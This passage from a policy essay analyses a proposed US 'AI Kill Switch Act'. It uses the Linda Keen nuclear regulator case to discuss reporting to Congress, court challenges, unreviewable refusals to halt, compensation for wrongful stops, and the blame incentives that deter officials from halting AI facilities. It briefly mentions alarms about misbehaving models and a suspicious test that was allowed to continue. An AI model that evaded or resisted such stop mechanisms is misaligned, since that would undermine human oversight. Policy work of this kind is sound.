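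Keen asked the courts to cancel the decision. Daily Kos quotes her claim that the cabinet had acted unfairly and that public comments by Harper and two ministers suggested bias. The government replied that she had held the presidency at its pleasure. The judge agreed and dismissed her case in April 2009. Chase's *Ottawa's ouster of nuclear watchdog lawful, court rules* (2009) reports that he ruled the government did not have to prove misconduct and had treated her fairly. Kennedy's *Linda Keen looking at appealing decision* (2009) reports her saying that the ruling showed nonpartisan posts like hers were "politically perilous".

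The cabinet removed Keen only as president of the commission, according to the Federal Court of Canada's judgment in *Keen v. Attorney General of Canada* (2009), a detail many summaries omit. She remained a member until she gave up that seat in September 2008. A drafter who gives the stop power to a commission's chair should expect the same tactic, because a country's president who can choose the chair can usually give the position to another member. Even before *Slaughter*, protecting members from dismissal would not have protected the chair's emergency power.

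Parliament's intervention was easier to justify than Keen's dismissal. Members debated the risk in public, took a recorded decision about one reactor and limited it to 120 days. By the time the cabinet removed Keen, the reactor had been running for a month, so her removal did nothing for patients and could only affect how the commission behaved next time. The government's best defence is that ministers who had lost trust in a regulator's judgment did not have to wait for another crisis before replacing her. But a holder who expects to be fired for keeping a popular facility shut is less likely to use the legal power to do so.

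The commission's mandate had also given it little reason to weigh the harm from a shutdown. An AI statute should require the holder to consider hospitals and other services that depend on a facility, so that politicians don't have to correct a decision that ignored them. The July text of the AI Kill Switch Act from the U.S. House of Representatives similarly directs the homeland security secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to switch dependent services to a backup or an older model. Such backups would also protect the holder politically, since the pressure on Keen's commission came from patients who had few other sources of isotopes. The isotope supply remained fragile, and in May 2009 a leak unrelated to the pumps closed the same reactor for 15 months.

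### Reports to Congress

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the secretary must report to Congress after ordering a company to act. The report must cover the finding that led to the order, each action ordered and the company concerned. The bill sets no deadline for the report, whereas the 2014 nuclear reporting law gives the chairman one day to notify Congress. The bill also requires no update while the order lasts and no notice when it ends.

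The bill does not require publication either, and it exempts from freedom of information laws any nonpublic information that a company submits. That exemption is reasonable for security flaws and trade secrets, but it should not cover the holder's name, the legal basis for the order or its end date.

If officials must give a full explanation very early, they may be slow to abandon a theory they have committed to in public. Congress could instead ask for a one-page notice within 24 hours and a complete report after 30 days. The report should list any evidence that turned out to be wrong.

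The larger gap is that, under this bill, a secretary who refuses to order a halt does not have to tell Congress or anyone else. OpenAI's staff made a similar choice on June 27 when they let a suspicious test continue, and the public knows about it only because the company disclosed it.

### Challenging an order in court

The bill gives a halted company two routes, with these deadlines:

| Step | Deadline | If the deadline passes |
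|---|---|---|
| Company asks the secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order | The company loses this route but may still go to court |
| Secretary answers | Five days after the request | Silence counts as refusal |
| Company petitions the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit | 60 days after the order | The company probably loses its right to review |
| Court decides | None | The order stands unless the court suspends it |

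Treating silence as refusal at least prevents a secretary from delaying a lawsuit by never answering. If the company asks at the last permitted moment and hears nothing, its request counts as refused after seven days.

The D.C. Circuit usually refuses to hear a company's petition while the company is asking the agency to reconsider, and it dismissed a power company's case for that reason in *Clifton Power v. FERC* (2002). A company that used the 48-hour route could therefore be unable to go to court for up to five days. The bill should expressly allow a company to seek reconsideration and court review at the same time.

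A court can suspend an order while it considers a case, but judges weigh the public interest as well as the company's losses. If a secretary claims that lives are at risk, few judges will let the facility restart during the first days. A final decision could take much longer. In 2024, the D.C. Circuit took seven months to decide TikTok's challenge to the law that required its sale. Companies also had to bring challenges to that law directly to the D.C. Circuit. An AI statute could require a hearing within ten days, though judges would then have less time to understand the evidence.

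Only the company named in the order may seek court review under the bill. A hospital that lost access to a model, or a cloud company whose facility was shut down, would have to rely on general administrative law. The government would probably argue that Congress had excluded them on purpose.

Judges normally uphold or reject an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time, but the bill does not require the secretary to put any reasons in the order. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges also interpret statutes without deferring to the agency, so a court could reach its own reading of "structured testing" weeks after the secretary had to guess what the term meant. A cautious secretary may therefore delay the order until lawyers have prepared a fuller file. In the earlier cost example, one day's delay would cost $96 million per alarm. The statute could reduce the temptation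 to delay by requiring two or three sentences of reasons with the order and giving the secretary 72 hours to add the evidence already in hand when it was issued.

### Who reviews a refusal to act

Almost nobody could make the secretary order a halt. Under the bill, the secretary "may" order one, and courts rarely review a decision not to enforce a law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against drugs used in executions. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such refusals, partly because agencies have to choose how to use limited staff.

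Workplace safety law makes an unusual exception for a worker who may be hurt by an imminent danger. The worker can sue to make the labor secretary ask a court to remove the danger if the secretary has arbitrarily failed to do so. Workers at a Pennsylvania meat plant who feared catching COVID-19 sued in July 2020. A judge dismissed the case about eight months later, ruling that workers could sue only when the secretary had rejected an inspector's recommendation to act.

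That example is a reason not to rely on courts to correct a failure to order a stop. Even a successful lawsuit would usually come after the harm, and a company could use the same right to sue to try to close a competitor. Reviewing declined alarms, as the specimen clause provides, would be quicker, especially if the government's own model testers or a company's safety staff could take an alarm directly to the commission. The judge's reading in Pennsylvania suggests requiring an explanation when the holder of the power declines a qualified inspector's recommendation to halt. The holder should have to give written reasons within a day.

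### Paying for a wrongful stop

The July text contains no compensation clause, and general law would probably not provide compensation for a shutdown. In 1942 the government ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could help produce other metals for the war. The owners asked for compensation, but in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958) the Supreme Court refused it, partly because the government had not taken possession of the mines. In 1951 the Court had allowed compensation for a coal mine that officials had seized and kept running. By that logic, a company would probably receive nothing if its chips sat idle, but would have a strong claim if the government used them for its own work.

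Suing for negligence would be no easier. The law that permits most such claims against the federal government excludes decisions that involve policy judgment. It also excludes damage from quarantines, which resemble stop orders because officials impose them before they know exactly who is dangerous.

Compensation would shift the cost of a wrongful stop from one company to taxpayers. But AI companies might report a misbehaving model sooner if a false alarm could not ruin them. The Agriculture Department similarly pays farmers for animals it destroys to stop a disease, partly so that they will report sick animals early. In the cost example, paying for every wrongful stop by a single official would average $90 million per alarm. If an independent commission reviewed each decision after 24 hours, the average would be about $35 million.

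Compensation for a halt should cover direct costs, such as idle machines and refunds to customers, but not a fall in the share price. Full compensation would go too far, because a company could be paid for all its losses from a halt that its own weak controls caused. Companies that reported late or hid evidence should receive nothing. The money should come from the Treasury's general fund for court judgments, since an agency that paid from its own budget would have a reason not to order halts.

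If a company is paid only when the government admits that an order was unjustified, officials have a reason to keep defending bad orders. The law could instead entitle the company to its direct costs whenever an investigation fails to confirm a listed event. No one would have to decide whether the official was at fault, since the official may have acted sensibly on evidence that later proved wrong.

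### Why a holder may prefer to do nothing

An official who stops a major AI service will hear from angry customers within minutes. Even if the stop prevents a disaster, the company can say that the disaster would never have happened. An official who ignores a real alarm may face no complaint unless the harm is large and someone traces it back. Australia, for example, did not notice the Medicare breach on its own.

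The earlier cost example shows how far this might shift a decision. There, the official would order a halt once the chance that the alarm was real reached about 5 percent. Suppose the official wants to minimize blame instead of total losses, and expects blame for 80 percent of the cost of a wrongful stop but only 5 percent of the harm from failing to order a necessary one. That official would wait until the chance exceeded 44 percent. The percentages are invented, but even a milder imbalance would leave many serious alarms unanswered.

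Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared American presidential votes with disaster spending by county. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for money spent preparing for one, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. A warranted stop is a form of prevention, so whoever orders it may also get little credit.

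Psychologists have found that people often judge harm from an action more harshly than equal or greater harm from inaction. In experiments by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990), many people said they would refuse to vaccinate a child even when the vaccine was less likely than the disease to kill the child. Later researchers disputed how common this tendency is, and it may not hold for trained officials, whose job is to act.

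The history of drug regulation suggests that it matters what happens when an official doesn't act. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, who ran the Food and Drug Administration, complained that Congress had often held hearings to criticize his agency for approving drugs but never for failing to approve one. Because a drug needs approval before sale, an official who fears blame keeps it off the market. If an AI facility needs no approval to run, an official with the same fear hesitates to stop it, and it keeps running. Chips that stop working unless their license is renewed would reverse that bias but cause more needless halts.

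A visible disaster can also push officials to act instead of wait. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after its second fatal crash, although no regulator had grounded it after the first. After the first deadly AI accident, a secretary may be tempted to stop facilities on weak evidence for fear of being blamed for missing a second one. A fixed list of triggering events and a short expiry date would matter most then.

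In a 1999 review of experiments on accountability, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people weighed evidence more carefully when they expected to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. People who knew what the audience wanted to hear tended to say it. A president who has publicly praised or attacked a company is therefore a poor judge of how the holder handled an alarm about that company. An inspector general could do better by reviewing a random sample of alarms each year, including those that led to no order, and judging each decision on what the holder knew at the time.
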